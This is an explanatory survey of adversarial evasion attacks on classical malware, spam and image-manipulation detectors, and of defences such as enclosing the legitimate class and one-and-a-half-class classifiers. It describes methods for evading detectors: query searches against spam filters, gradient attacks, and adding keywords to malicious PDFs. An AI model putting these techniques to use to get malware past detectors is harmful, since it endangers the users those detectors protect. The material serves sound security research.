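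All these rates depend on the assumption that the density of inputs never falls below a fixed minimum anywhere in the feature space. This rules out empty regions, and therefore blind spots. The two-sided bound doesn't need this assumption, so it is the part of the theory that is relevant to enclosure.

### Enclosure and resistance to small changes

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss enclosure, but their bound implies that removing a blind spot doesn't reduce the adversarial excess risk if the blind spot is more than r away from every malicious input. Removing it requires extra boundary between the blind spot and the legitimate data, which raises B_r(f) wherever that boundary passes within r of legitimate inputs.

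*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) contains an example that illustrates this, although it is used there to make a point about histogram classifiers. A histogram classifier divides the feature space into cells and labels each cell by a majority vote of the training examples in it. Empty cells get a default label. If that default is "malicious", the histogram encloses the legitimate class.

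In the example, half of all inputs are legitimate and spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. The rest are malicious and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The histogram flags the empty gap between the two groups and makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can turn every legitimate input above 0.15 into a false alarm, and these make up 20% of all inputs.

The table extends the example to inputs below 0, which the histogram also flags, and compares its boundary with two others.

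| Inputs labelled legitimate | Share of inputs within 0.1 of a label change | Change needed to evade, starting from 0.5 | New malicious input at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 0.375 | 0% | 0.125 | accepted |
| 0 to 0.25 (histogram) | 40% | 0.25 | flagged |
| −0.125 to 0.375 | 0% | 0.125 | flagged |

Unlike the open boundary, the histogram catches the new malicious input. It also doubles the change that an evader starting from 0.5 must make. But 80% of legitimate inputs (40% of all inputs) are within 0.1 of a false alarm. Improving either enclosure or resistance to small changes can therefore make the other worse.

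The looser closed boundary provides both because the classes are far enough apart to leave a margin of more than 0.1 around each. But it also leaves a blind spot on either side of the legitimate data. For example, it would accept a new malicious input at −0.1, which the histogram would flag.

Leaving a margin matters more as the number of features grows. Suppose legitimate inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 and the boundary is the ball's surface. With two features, about 10% of legitimate inputs lie within 0.05 of the boundary. With twenty features, 64% do, and with a hundred, 99.4% do.

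More data doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri trained a histogram and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, on two interlocking crescents of points. They measured astuteness, the share of inputs for which a classifier correctly labels both the input and every point within distance r. As the training set grew, the nearest-neighbour classifier's astuteness approached 100%, but the histogram's settled at about 50%. They suggest this is likely because the cells shrink as data accumulate, so empty cells with the default label get closer to the examples of the other class.

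B_r(f) weights false alarms and evasions equally, but an evader has no reason to alter legitimate inputs. Shrinking the legitimate region can't shorten the distance an evader must cover, because any change that moves a malicious input into the smaller region would also have moved it into the larger one. The added susceptibility affects legitimate users, whose inputs change for ordinary reasons, such as an update to the software that writes their PDFs. It also helps an attacker who wants to disrupt a service by causing false alarms. A designer comparing boundaries should therefore separately measure how many malicious inputs are within r of acceptance and how many legitimate ones are within r of a false alarm.

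### Finding a cheap evasion by trial and error

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier can submit inputs and see which ones get through. If the attacker has one malicious and one legitimate input, and can produce anything in between, finding some evading input is easy. A binary search along the line between the two takes ten queries to locate a point where the classifier's decision changes, to within a thousandth of the line's length. Finding an evading input close to the attack the attacker wants to carry out is harder. In this line of work, the cost of an input is its distance from that ideal attack.

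For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek show how an attacker can evade detection at a cost within any chosen percentage of the minimum. The attacker changes a malicious input into a legitimate one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have nonzero weight. Starting from a point just on the legitimate side of the boundary, the attacker then measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the label, which gives that feature's relative weight. If the cost is a weighted sum of the feature changes, the attacker only needs to change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

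When features can only be present or absent, like words in an email, working out whether a given word can ever affect the label becomes NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. But the attacker does not need to know which words can affect the label. If every word change counts equally, the spammer can start from a legitimate message, treat it as a heavily altered version of the spam, and repeatedly undo a change or replace two changes with one. The result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes needed to evade the classifier.

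Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using a list of 1,000 common words, the simulated spammer needed a median of 25,000 queries and 34 changed words to get past a naive Bayes filter, and 10,000 queries and 12 words to get past a maximum entropy filter. The number of changes was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. Across all the word lists they tried, the search could not start in 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the maximum entropy filter, because no word swap in the email body changed the label.

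For curved boundaries, the difficulty depends on which class occupies the convex region and on how the cost combines changes to different features. Nelson and colleagues prove the following, where D is the number of features.

| Convex region | Cost is a weighted sum of changes | Cost is Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious class | polynomial, roughly proportional to D | exponential in D |
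| Legitimate class | polynomial, roughly D⁵ | polynomial, roughly D⁵ |

Suppose the malicious region is convex and the attacker starts inside it, looking for the lowest-cost way out. If cost is a weighted sum of the sizes of the feature changes, the points up to a given cost form a diamond-shaped body with two corners per feature, each reached by changing only that feature. If the detector flags every corner, it must also flag everything between them, so no evasion is possible at that cost. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evading input and can try a lower cost. With 100 features and a minimum cost initially known only to within a factor of 100, the attacker needs at most 1,200 queries to get within 10% of the minimum.

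With Euclidean distance, the points within a given distance of the attacker's original input form a ball. A ball has no corners to check, and the nearest point that evades the classifier could be in any direction. For 100 features, every algorithm needs at least 10³⁷ queries in the worst case to guarantee finding an evading point whose distance is within 10% of the minimum. Even guaranteeing one within twice the minimum distance takes more than a million queries.

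A convex enclosure of the legitimate class removes this difficulty. The attacker now has to find out whether the legitimate region overlaps the set of inputs close enough to the one they want to send, which is also convex. Starting from a known legitimate input, the attacker queries the classifier to take a random walk through the legitimate region. If none of the sampled points is close enough, the attacker cuts the region through the middle of the sample and discards the side that can't contain a closer one. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The method works whether distance is Euclidean or a weighted sum.

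The protection therefore has to come from the minimum cost of evasion, although finding an evasion at that cost may still take too many queries in practice. For 100 features, D⁵ is ten billion queries before constant factors, but that figure is for one algorithm, and a better one might need far fewer.

Kernel classifiers often enclose legitimate data in non-convex regions, because the data can form several clusters. Nelson and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover these regions, and they leave the case of SVMs open. An extreme case from Lowd and Meek suggests that separate clusters can make it hard to find evasions close to the input the attacker wants to use. Suppose a detector accepts exactly two inputs, and the attacker knows only the one farther from that preferred input. Finding the other takes a lucky guess or a search that grows exponentially with the number of features. Until then,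 the attacker can evade the detector only by copying the known input exactly.

These results apply to an attacker who can query any point in feature space, but Nelson and colleagues point out that constructing a real email or file with the chosen features is generally difficult.

### Guarantees for nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers

Theorists have proved that some classifiers become more robust with more data, provided the classes or the training examples are far enough apart. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to the input. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) shows that this classifier's robustness depends on k and on whether the classes mix.

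Suppose 10% of the inputs in some region are malicious and k is 3. About one in a thousand groups of three neighbours is then entirely malicious, and with enough data such a group will lie very close to any input in the region. The change needed to flip the label therefore shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The same happens for any fixed k wherever the classes mix. Where they don't, a fixed k is safe for inputs more than r inside their own class.

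A k-nearest-neighbour classifier eventually becomes as robust as the most accurate possible classifier if k grows as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. For 10,000 examples with ten features, k would be about 960, ignoring constant factors. Wang and colleagues consider this too many neighbours for practical use, and don't know whether a smaller k would be enough.

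The most accurate classifier may be fragile, so Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, aim for the one with the highest astuteness instead. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes the fewest training examples needed to leave opposite classes at least 2r apart, which makes room for a margin of r around each class. The designer then trains a classifier on the remaining examples.

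Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, as the amount of training data grows without limit, a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches 100% astuteness at any radius below r if the classes are more than 2r apart, even without pruning. If the classes are closer together or overlap, it approaches the best astuteness any classifier could achieve, provided the designer prunes the data first. The same is true of kernel classifiers if the kernel fades quickly enough, as the RBF kernel does, and γ increases with the amount of data. These kernel classifiers are weighted votes among the training examples and, unlike an SVM, have no constant b.

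Classifiers trained on finite data can fall well short of these limits. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on 569 breast tumours described by three features, averaging the test error over attacks of different sizes. Pruned k-nearest neighbours had an error of 8.9%, and a pruned single-neighbour method designed by Wang and colleagues had 9.6%. Two neural networks trained on attacked examples had 6.8% and 7.0%. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which fits a polynomial in each cell of the feature space and chooses the cell sizes by testing them under attack, had the lowest error, 6.4%.

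None of these theorems requires the classifier to enclose the legitimate class. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels every point by its closest training example, however far away, so its legitimate region can extend indefinitely. In the earlier example, legitimate inputs lie between 0 and 0.25 and malicious ones above 0.5, so the classifier puts its boundary near 0.375 and accepts everything below it. No change of 0.1 moves any of these inputs across the boundary, but the classifier still accepts the new malicious input at −0.5. A weighted vote with an RBF kernel does the same, because far from the data the nearest examples outweigh all the others.

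Attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers can still produce images that resemble the target class. In an experiment from *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), an attack moved images of handwritten digits away from their neighbours in the true class and towards neighbours in other classes, and the altered images began to look like digits from the target class. Wang and colleagues similarly found that attacks on images of the digit 1 added a faint horizontal stroke or the shadow of a 7. But the first attack was designed to move images towards training examples from other classes, so the resemblance doesn't show that the boundary forces an attacker to imitate them. The classifier will label even random noise as a digit, because every image has a nearest neighbour.

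## Simulated attacks on standard linear and nonlinear classifiers

Whether an evasion attack ends in a blind spot or among legitimate inputs depends on both the decision boundary and how the attacker searches. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks on linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and neural networks, none of which were designed to enclose the legitimate class. Their work prompted the enclosure claim and includes an example of a classifier that looked secure because the attacker's search was weak.

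### Descending the score

The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and repeatedly moves x a fixed distance against the gradient ∇g(x). If this takes x beyond the attack budget, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The search ends when another step would barely lower the score. Keyword counts are whole numbers, so for PDF files the attacker changes one count at a time, choosing the permitted change that best fits the gradient.

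For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the attack always heads the same way. For an RBF SVM, the direction of descent is

−∇g(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

The signs of the weights αᵢ make each malicious training example push x away and each legitimate one pull it closer, but distant examples have almost no effect. A malicious input usually starts near other malicious examples, so their push tends to dominate and can send the input to a region with no legitimate examples.

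This can happen in the earlier one-feature example, which had a malicious training example at +1, a legitimate one at −1 and γ = 1. With b = +0.1, the classifier labels everything above −0.07 malicious. If the attacker starts at 1.5, the attack moves the input right, away from the malicious example at +1, and the score falls from 0.88 towards 0.1 but never reaches zero. The attack fails even with an unlimited budget, although evading inputs begin 1.57 units to the left of the starting point.

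### Adding a density term

To keep the search out of empty space, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker a second objective, which rewards closeness to known legitimate inputs. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the attacker's n legitimate examples and roughly estimates how common legitimate inputs are around x. The bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence extends, and λ sets the weight of the whole term, so the attack is plain gradient descent when λ = 0.

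In the one-feature example, the density term with h = 2 and λ = 6 reverses the direction of the attack, which otherwise moves away from malicious examples. The input now moves left from 1.5, crosses the boundary at −0.07 and, if the budget allows, stops at −1, where it matches the legitimate training example.

The density term can also make the attack worse. With b = −0.1, the boundary is open on the right, and the classifier accepts everything above 2.52. Plain descent from 1.5 reaches that region after 1.02 units, while the attack with the density term moves left and needs 1.43 units to evade. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 would therefore succeed only without the density term. Biggio and colleagues warn in their 2014 chapter that the term can cause the attack to miss evading points in empty space, especially when the budget is small.

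An attacker with limited knowledge has another reason to use the density term. The substitute classifier and the target learn from different examples, so they may disagree in regions where neither had training data. A point that evades the substitute there may not evade the target. The two classifiers are more likely to agree near legitimate examples.

### Changing a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They treated 3s as malicious and 7s as legitimate, trained a linear SVM on 100 images and gave the attacker perfect knowledge. Each image has 784 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. The attacker could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white.

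With λ = 0, the score fell quickly and the SVM soon classified the altered 3 as a 7, but the image looked only slightly like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image was a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

The demonstration used a single image, but that is enough to prove that an attacker could evade this classifier without imitating a 7. The second image resembled a 7 because the density term favored images that did. Against this linear SVM, the density term only slowed the attack.

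### Evading PDF malware detectors

For a more realistic test, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious PDFs and 500 legitimate ones. They split the files at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the results. The features were counts of about 100 keywords drawn from each training set, with each count capped at 100. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but not remove any.

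Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. A test set contained about 250 legitimate files, so roughly one was flagged per set. The exact evasion rates may therefore depend heavily on the scores of one or two unusual files.

The attacker either had perfect knowledge of the target classifier or used a substitute trained on only 100 files, whose labels came from querying the target. The table summarises the results.

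| Target | Plain descent (λ = 0) | With the density term (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions | Harder to evade |
| RBF SVM | Held out longer than the linear SVM | With γ = 1, much easier to evade under perfect knowledge, but not significantly easier under limited knowledge |
| Neural network | Seemed by far the most secure | Much easier to evade under both perfect and limited knowledge |

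The attack on the linear SVM just added the same keyword repeatedly, usually /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing on the web. A legitimate file needs this keyword only once, so a malicious file with ten copies probably lies in a blind spot. Biggio and colleagues didn't measure how far the altered files were from legitimate ones, but the attack is fairly direct evidence that an attacker limited to a few additions can reach and use such a region.

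Without the density term, attackers who lacked full knowledge of the detectors and developed their attacks on a substitute succeeded only slightly less often than those who developed them on the target. Han and Rubinstein later found a larger difference on MNIST, where attacks developed on one RBF SVM worked 65% to 72% of the time on others trained on different images.

### Why the neural network looked secure

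The network had one hidden layer and used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes any number s into the range from 0 to 1. If s is the network's raw output and p is the result of applying the sigmoid to it, then

∇p = p(1 − p)∇s

If the threshold is p = 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary. For a malicious file with s = 10, it is about 0.000045, so for the same slope in s, the slope of p is about 5,500 times smaller than at the boundary. Each hidden unit also applies a sigmoid, which can flatten the score further.

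The attack takes steps of equal length, so a shallow slope doesn't slow it down directly. But a step across a nearly flat region barely lowers the score, which triggers the stopping rule. Biggio and colleagues found that, for most malicious files, gradient descent on the network without the density term stopped after a few steps. The density term has its own slope, so it could get the search moving again.

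This is another case of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that a designer can cause gradient masking unintentionally. Nobody built the 2013 network to resist attacks, and its flat regions were a side effect of the sigmoid.

An attacker could also have avoided part of the problem by minimising s instead of p. Since p always rises with s, both give the same boundary and the same best evading inputs, but s lacks the flattening that the last step introduces in p. The classifier's apparent security therefore depended on which of the two scores the attacker minimised.

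The reversal is ambiguous evidence about imitation, because the density term both gave the search a slope to follow and drew files towards legitimate ones. The network may have been hard to evade without imitating legitimate files, or any slope in a useful direction may have been enough for the search to succeed. Minimising s without a density term would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

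### Checking whether the attack has failed

A search can miss inputs that evade a classifier, so a security evaluation curve gives only an upper bound on the detection rate under the best possible attack. The true rate may be much lower. A fair comparison would run several attacks on each classifier and plot the most successful one. In the PDF experiment, this means comparing the linear SVM under plain descent with the neural network under descent with the density term.

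*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple check for a search that gets stuck in a flat region, which is to remove the limit on the size of the change and run the attack again. If the attacker can change the features freely, some inputs of the other class are then certain to be within reach, so if the attack still fails, the search caused the failure. Plain descent in the one-feature example with b = +0.1 fails this check. The check is less conclusive under an add-only constraint, because evading inputs may be out of reach even with no limit on the size of the change.

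Pintor and colleagues also report that implementations of a popular gradient attack in four widely used software libraries returned the last point of the search, even when an earlier point had evaded the classifier. They propose six automatic checks for such failures but caution that a classifier can pass all of them and still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

Gradient masking remained common after 2013. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences presented that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, relied on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported a more recent case. It plotted how the quantity that the attacker tries to minimise varies around an input. The surface had so many spikes and small dips that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find evading images.

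The density term has fallen out of use. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, suggest that modern data sets are larger and cover the space more evenly, so attackers may need the term less.

### Kernel smoothness and attack success

Han and Rubinstein measured how much raising γ hinders gradient descent attacks on RBF SVMs. They used MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits, and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps. More steps would have raised the success rate but would also have made the changes to the images obvious to a person.

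They also looked for a way to predict vulnerability without running an attack. Their predictor is the percentage of support vectors (training examples with nonzero weights) in the attacked class that lie within 2/√γ of a support vector from the opposite class. At that distance the RBF similarity is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so the predictor measures how often the two classes are close enough to influence each other noticeably. If they are further apart, the search can get trapped in the flat gap between them.

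The table shows three of their experiments.

| Attack | γ | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 to 4 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| | 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| USPS, 1 to 0 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | 0.03 | 99.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| | 0.06 | 99.4% | 8.0% | 98.3% |
| Spambase, spam to legitimate | 0.2 | 91.3% | 41.8% | 100% |
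| | 10 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 94.6% |
| | 100 | 91.4% | 13.3% | 41.7% |

Attack success fell sharply over a fairly narrow range of γ, while accuracy barely changed. Han and Rubinstein call the drop a phase transition and note that raising γ beyond it brings little further benefit. The same attack succeeded every time against linear SVMs on MNIST.

The effect was weaker in some cases when the attacker had to keep the changes small. With caps on both the total change and the change to any one pixel, attacks turning a 3 into a 4 succeeded 34.5% of the time at γ = 0.01 and 12.5% at γ = 0.125, so much of the original difference for this pair came from attacks that altered the image a lot.

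The predictor usually falls along with attack success, but it does not reliably indicate the success rate. On USPS, it was still 98.3% when only 8.0% of attacks worked. Any measure that falls as γ rises would also correlate with attack success in these experiments. Since the predictor estimates how often gradient descent will succeed, a low value could mean either a secure classifier or a masked gradient.

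### A different attack on the same classifiers

Han and Rubinstein's second attack helps distinguish these possibilities. It applies to classifiers with more than two classes, which compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. If f₁ is the highest score and f₂ the second highest, gradient descent can lower both without changing their order. The second attack instead lowers the ratio f₁/f₂.

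Against RBF SVMs trained on all ten MNIST digits with γ = 0.5, gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time. The ratio attack succeeded every time, both at this γ and at others from 0.01 to 10. The total change to the pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 18 for both attacks, counting only the successes for gradient descent. The high γ usually stopped gradient descent from finding evading images, but those images still existed.

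The nonlinear classifier had no advantage over a linear one in this comparison. The ratio attack also succeeded every time against linear SVMs, where it changed the pixels by a total of about 20, compared with 18 for the nonlinear classifier. The attack doesn't minimize the change, so the linear SVMs weren't necessarily harder to evade.

The ratio attack also has limits. On USPS it raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the second-highest score was always negative, and lowering the ratio then no longer brings the top two scores together. The same problem made it difficult to turn other MNIST digits into a 0. Han and Rubinstein doubled the success rate by first turning the digit into a 6 and then turning the 6 into a 0, which showed that the direct search had missed existing images that evade the classifier.

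The attack doesn't work on an ordinary two-class malware detector. The score for "legitimate" is the negative of the score for "malicious", so their ratio is always −1 and its gradient is zero. Han and Rubinstein's results for pairs of digits and for spam were therefore not checked this way, and gradient masking may account for much of the robustness they found there.

### How much of the nonlinear advantage was real

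Some nonlinear classifiers seem harder to evade than linear ones, even when gradient descent works properly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes gradient attacks on classifiers that distinguish 8s from 9s, where the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. The nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable. The RBF SVMs in this experiment had γ = 0.01, a value at which gradient descent succeeded in at least 94% of Han and Rubinstein's attacks on pairs of MNIST digits. The advantage therefore probably doesn't come from gradient descent getting stuck.

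The same experiments compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of each type of classifier, and the strongly regularised version was consistently harder to evade. This agrees with the theory that an attacker must change the input more when the classifier's score changes slowly, and it suggests that the better way to make an RBF SVM robust is to keep it smooth.

Nonlinearity alone does not protect a classifier from evasion. The researchers attacked random forests with images developed on other classifiers, and small changes were often enough to cause misclassification. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's classification from 9 to 8. Decision trees take their thresholds from values in the training data, so a threshold can be very close to the usual value for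 one class.

Mathematical verification gives firmer evidence than an attack because it doesn't depend on a search. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, compute a range that must contain the classifier's score for every permitted change to an image. If the whole range lies on the correct side of the boundary, no permitted change can cause a misclassification. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the computed range can be wider than the true one.

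On MNIST, more robustness could be proved for SVMs with an RBF kernel than for those with linear or polynomial kernels. In one test, the RBF SVM was provably robust on every image when each pixel could change by up to 0.03, or about eight grey levels. For an ordinarily trained neural network, another verification tool could prove this for only about 10% of images. Some of the remaining 90% may be robust too, but these results show no sign of the security that the neural network seemed to have in 2013.

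The 2019 method may even understate the advantage of the RBF kernel. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) applies a more precise method to SVMs that separate two classes of images. The newer method proved significantly more robustness than the 2019 method for RBF kernels, but the same amount for linear kernels, since the 2019 method is already exact for linear kernels with two classes.

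These proofs do not contradict the success of Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack, even setting aside differences in how the SVMs were trained. The proofs cover changes of at most 0.03 per pixel, while the ratio attack can change a single pixel by up to 0.04 in its first step and by more in later steps. An RBF SVM can resist small changes spread over a whole image and still fail when an attacker makes larger changes to fewer pixels.

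Part of the nonlinear classifiers' advantage was therefore real, at least for smooth RBF kernels and small changes to digit images. Gradient masking accounted for much of the additional robustness at high γ and much of the neural network's lead on PDFs. It is unclear whether the RBF SVM's smaller lead on PDFs was real. The density term reduced that lead at γ = 1, and a better attack might have reduced it further. The digit results don't settle this, because an attacker who can add 50 keywords to a PDF isn't restricted to small changes.

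### From keyword counts to files

All these attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent the inputs. For the PDF detector, Biggio and colleagues argue that it is easy to change the file to match the new keyword counts. An attacker can insert comments to raise the /Comment count, add pages to raise /PageLayout, or embed harmless code that runs on opening to raise /OpenAction. Adding these keywords lowers the detector's score because they occur mainly in legitimate files.

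But the experiment didn't test whether the resulting files would open or their exploits would still run. It also let the attacker raise each keyword count separately, whereas adding one object to a real PDF can raise several counts at once, and some of the added keywords may raise the score.

Other features are much harder to turn back into an input. Some network detectors count short, overlapping sequences of bytes, so changing one byte alters several counts. For such cases, Biggio and colleagues suggest modifying the real object at each step of the descent to bring its features as close as possible to the next point of the attack. The attacker may end with a higher score than the simulation predicts, because there may be no real object with the features at which the unrestricted search would end.

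## Simulated attacks on classifiers built to enclose legitimate data

In *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) combined one-class classifiers, which enclose the legitimate region but often detect poorly, with two-class classifiers, which detect well but leave blind spots. They used the resulting one-and-a-half-class (1.5C) classifier to test enclosure, which they had proposed in 2013 but not tested. Training the classifier doesn't require the designer to guess how attackers will behave.

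### How the 1.5C classifier works

The system consists of four classifiers. Three of them score the input based on its features: a two-class classifier, a one-class classifier trained on legitimate examples and a one-class classifier trained on malicious examples. Higher scores mean the input is more likely to be malicious. The fourth classifier, the combiner, uses only these three scores. It is a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, trained only on the scores of legitimate examples, so it flags any input whose combination of scores is unusual for a legitimate one.

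The table shows how this should work for four kinds of input.

| Input | Two-class score | Score from the legitimate one-class model | Score from the malicious one-class model | Combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legitimate input | negative | negative | negative | accepts |
| Known type of malware | positive | positive | positive | flags |
| Malware in a blind spot | negative | positive | negative | flags |
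| Malware that imitates legitimate inputs | negative | negative | negative | accepts |

The combiner needs to be a one-class classifier too. A two-class combiner would be unlikely to flag the combination of scores in the third row, so it would have its own blind spot, in the scores rather than the features.

Even a one-class combiner doesn't guarantee that the legitimate region is closed in the original feature space. If all three base classifiers use RBF kernels, their scores approach constants far from the training data. All distant inputs then get nearly the same three scores, so the combiner either flags them all or accepts them all.

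The outcome depends partly on the scale of the scores. For example, the two-class scores of legitimate examples might range from −5 to −1, while both one-class scores range only from −0.4 to 0. With a small γ, the combiner would then accept roughly a ball of score combinations centred near (−3, −0.2, −0.2) with a radius of about 2. An input with the scores (−3, 0.5, −0.2) is well inside this ball, so the combiner would accept it even though the legitimate one-class model flags it. Putting the three scores on a common scale would make this less likely.

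### Tests on spam and PDF malware

Biggio and colleagues tested the system on the first 5,000 emails of the public TREC 2007 collection and on 2,000 PDF files. The features were the presence or absence of 500 words in each email and the counts of 114 keywords in each PDF. The two-class component was a linear SVM for spam and an RBF SVM for PDFs. They trained on half the data, tested on the other half and averaged the results over five random splits. They measured performance by the average detection rate at false positive rates between 0 and 1%.

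In the adaptive attack, an attacker with perfect knowledge followed the gradient of the target classifier's score. For the 1.5C classifier, this meant calculating the gradient through the combiner and all three base classifiers. An attacker with limited knowledge did the same on a substitute classifier trained on a fifth as much data. Spammers could add or disguise words, but the PDF attacker could only add keywords.

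On unmodified spam, the 1.5C classifier and the two-class SVM performed very well, while the one-class SVMs performed very badly. Biggio and colleagues attribute the one-class SVMs' poor performance to the large number of features and the strict limit on false positives. Legitimate emails vary so much that a one-class boundary has to be very loose to let 99% of them through, and much of the spam then fits inside it. As the attacker changed more words, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped sharply. The 1.5C classifier's rate fell more slowly, whether the attacker had perfect or limited knowledge.

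The one-class SVMs did somewhat better on PDFs than on spam, and were more secure than the two-class SVM once the attacker had added enough keywords. The 1.5C classifier was slightly less accurate than the two-class SVM on unmodified files but performed clearly better than all the others under attack. Its performance also declined more slowly than on spam, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the attacker being unable to remove keywords.

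These results are fairly good evidence that the 1.5C design makes evasion harder. They may overstate the benefit, because the combiner's score is nearly flat for inputs whose scores are far from those of legitimate examples. Flat regions like this made the 2013 neural network look more secure than it was. In 2015, Biggio and colleagues dropped the density term that had helped the search escape such regions, arguing that starting the search from several points would have much the same effect. That works only if at least one starting point is outside the flat region.

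The tests also measured how many changes the attacker needed, but not whether the evading emails and PDFs resembled legitimate ones. They support the idea that enclosing legitimate data makes evasion harder, but they don't show that it forces attackers to imitate that data.

### Tests on malicious scripts

Russu's thesis tests two other designs on files containing scripts. The first is an SVM with a Laplacian kernel. Russu took 5,000 training files and 5,000 test files from a collection of 17,826 PDFs containing JavaScript, 12,592 of them malicious. The features were counts of 100 JavaScript functions that tend to occur more often in malicious files, and the attacker could only add function calls.

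At a false positive rate of 1%, the SVM with unequal error costs and the SVM with unequal values of γ both detected more attacks than the standard SVM, and the one with unequal costs detected the most. The attack was adaptive, since it minimised the score of the classifier under test. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from enclosure. Russu chose the parameters by simulating attacks during training, which favours anything that makes evasion harder, including a smoother score. The standard SVM may also have enclosed the legitimate class already. In the limiting case where training examples have almost no similarity to each other, this mix of malicious and legitimate files gives b = +0.41, which closes the legitimate region.

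The second design is a 1.5C classifier built around a random forest. It has two base classifiers instead of three: the forest, trained on both classes, and a one-class RBF SVM, trained on legitimate files. A one-class combiner, also trained on legitimate files, makes the final decision. Russu tested the design on the same JavaScript collection and on 6,776 Flash files, 2,351 of them malicious. The classifiers were trained on 70% of each collection and tested on the rest, using the 100 features that best separated the classes.

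To simulate attackers imitating legitimate files, Russu added function calls from legitimate files to each malicious one, drawing on up to about 50 legitimate files for JavaScript and six for Flash. The forests' detection rates dropped considerably, especially on Flash. The 1.5C classifier remained much more secure, at false positive rates of 0.2% for JavaScript and 1% for Flash. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the better of two ordinary forests.

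This is weaker evidence than the 2015 tests because the attack was not adaptive. It added calls without using the 1.5C classifier's score, and it changed only the features, not the files themselves. It also imitated legitimate files poorly. If a typical legitimate file calls some function three times, a malicious file with the calls of 50 legitimate files added to it calls that function about 150 times. A forest may miss this because its trees treat all counts above their highest threshold alike. A one-class SVM flags the file because no legitimate file has counts like that.

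An attacker who knew about the one-class SVM would add fewer calls and keep the totals in a normal range. The thesis leaves more sophisticated attacks to future work. *Detection of malicious scripting code through discriminant and adversary-aware API analysis* (Maiorca, Russu and colleagues, 2017) describes its method for such files as reasonably robust against targeted attacks. Russu's simulation supports that description only for attackers who don't adapt to the one-class component.

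### Attacking one component or the whole system

In *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi built a 1.5C classifier to detect manipulated images. The legitimate images were unprocessed photographs. The manipulated ones had been enlarged, smoothed with a median filter or given more contrast, with a separate detector for each manipulation. Each detector consisted of four RBF SVMs, and its base classifiers used 686 features that describe how neighbouring pixels differ.

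On unattacked images, the 1.5C classifier was almost as accurate as the two-class SVM. The area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate was 0.99 for the 1.5C classifier and 1 for the two-class SVM. The one-class SVMs scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

Barni and colleagues then ran two attacks on 100 manipulated images per task. One targeted only the two-class SVM, and the other, an adaptive attack, targeted the whole 1.5C classifier. Both followed an approximate gradient and changed the pixels directly. The table gives the results, with attack size measured as the mean squared change per pixel, for pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255.

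| Manipulation | 1.5C fooled by the attack on the two-class SVM | 1.5C fooled by the adaptive attack | Mean squared change, attack on the two-class SVM | Mean squared change, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 0% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Median filter | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.60 |
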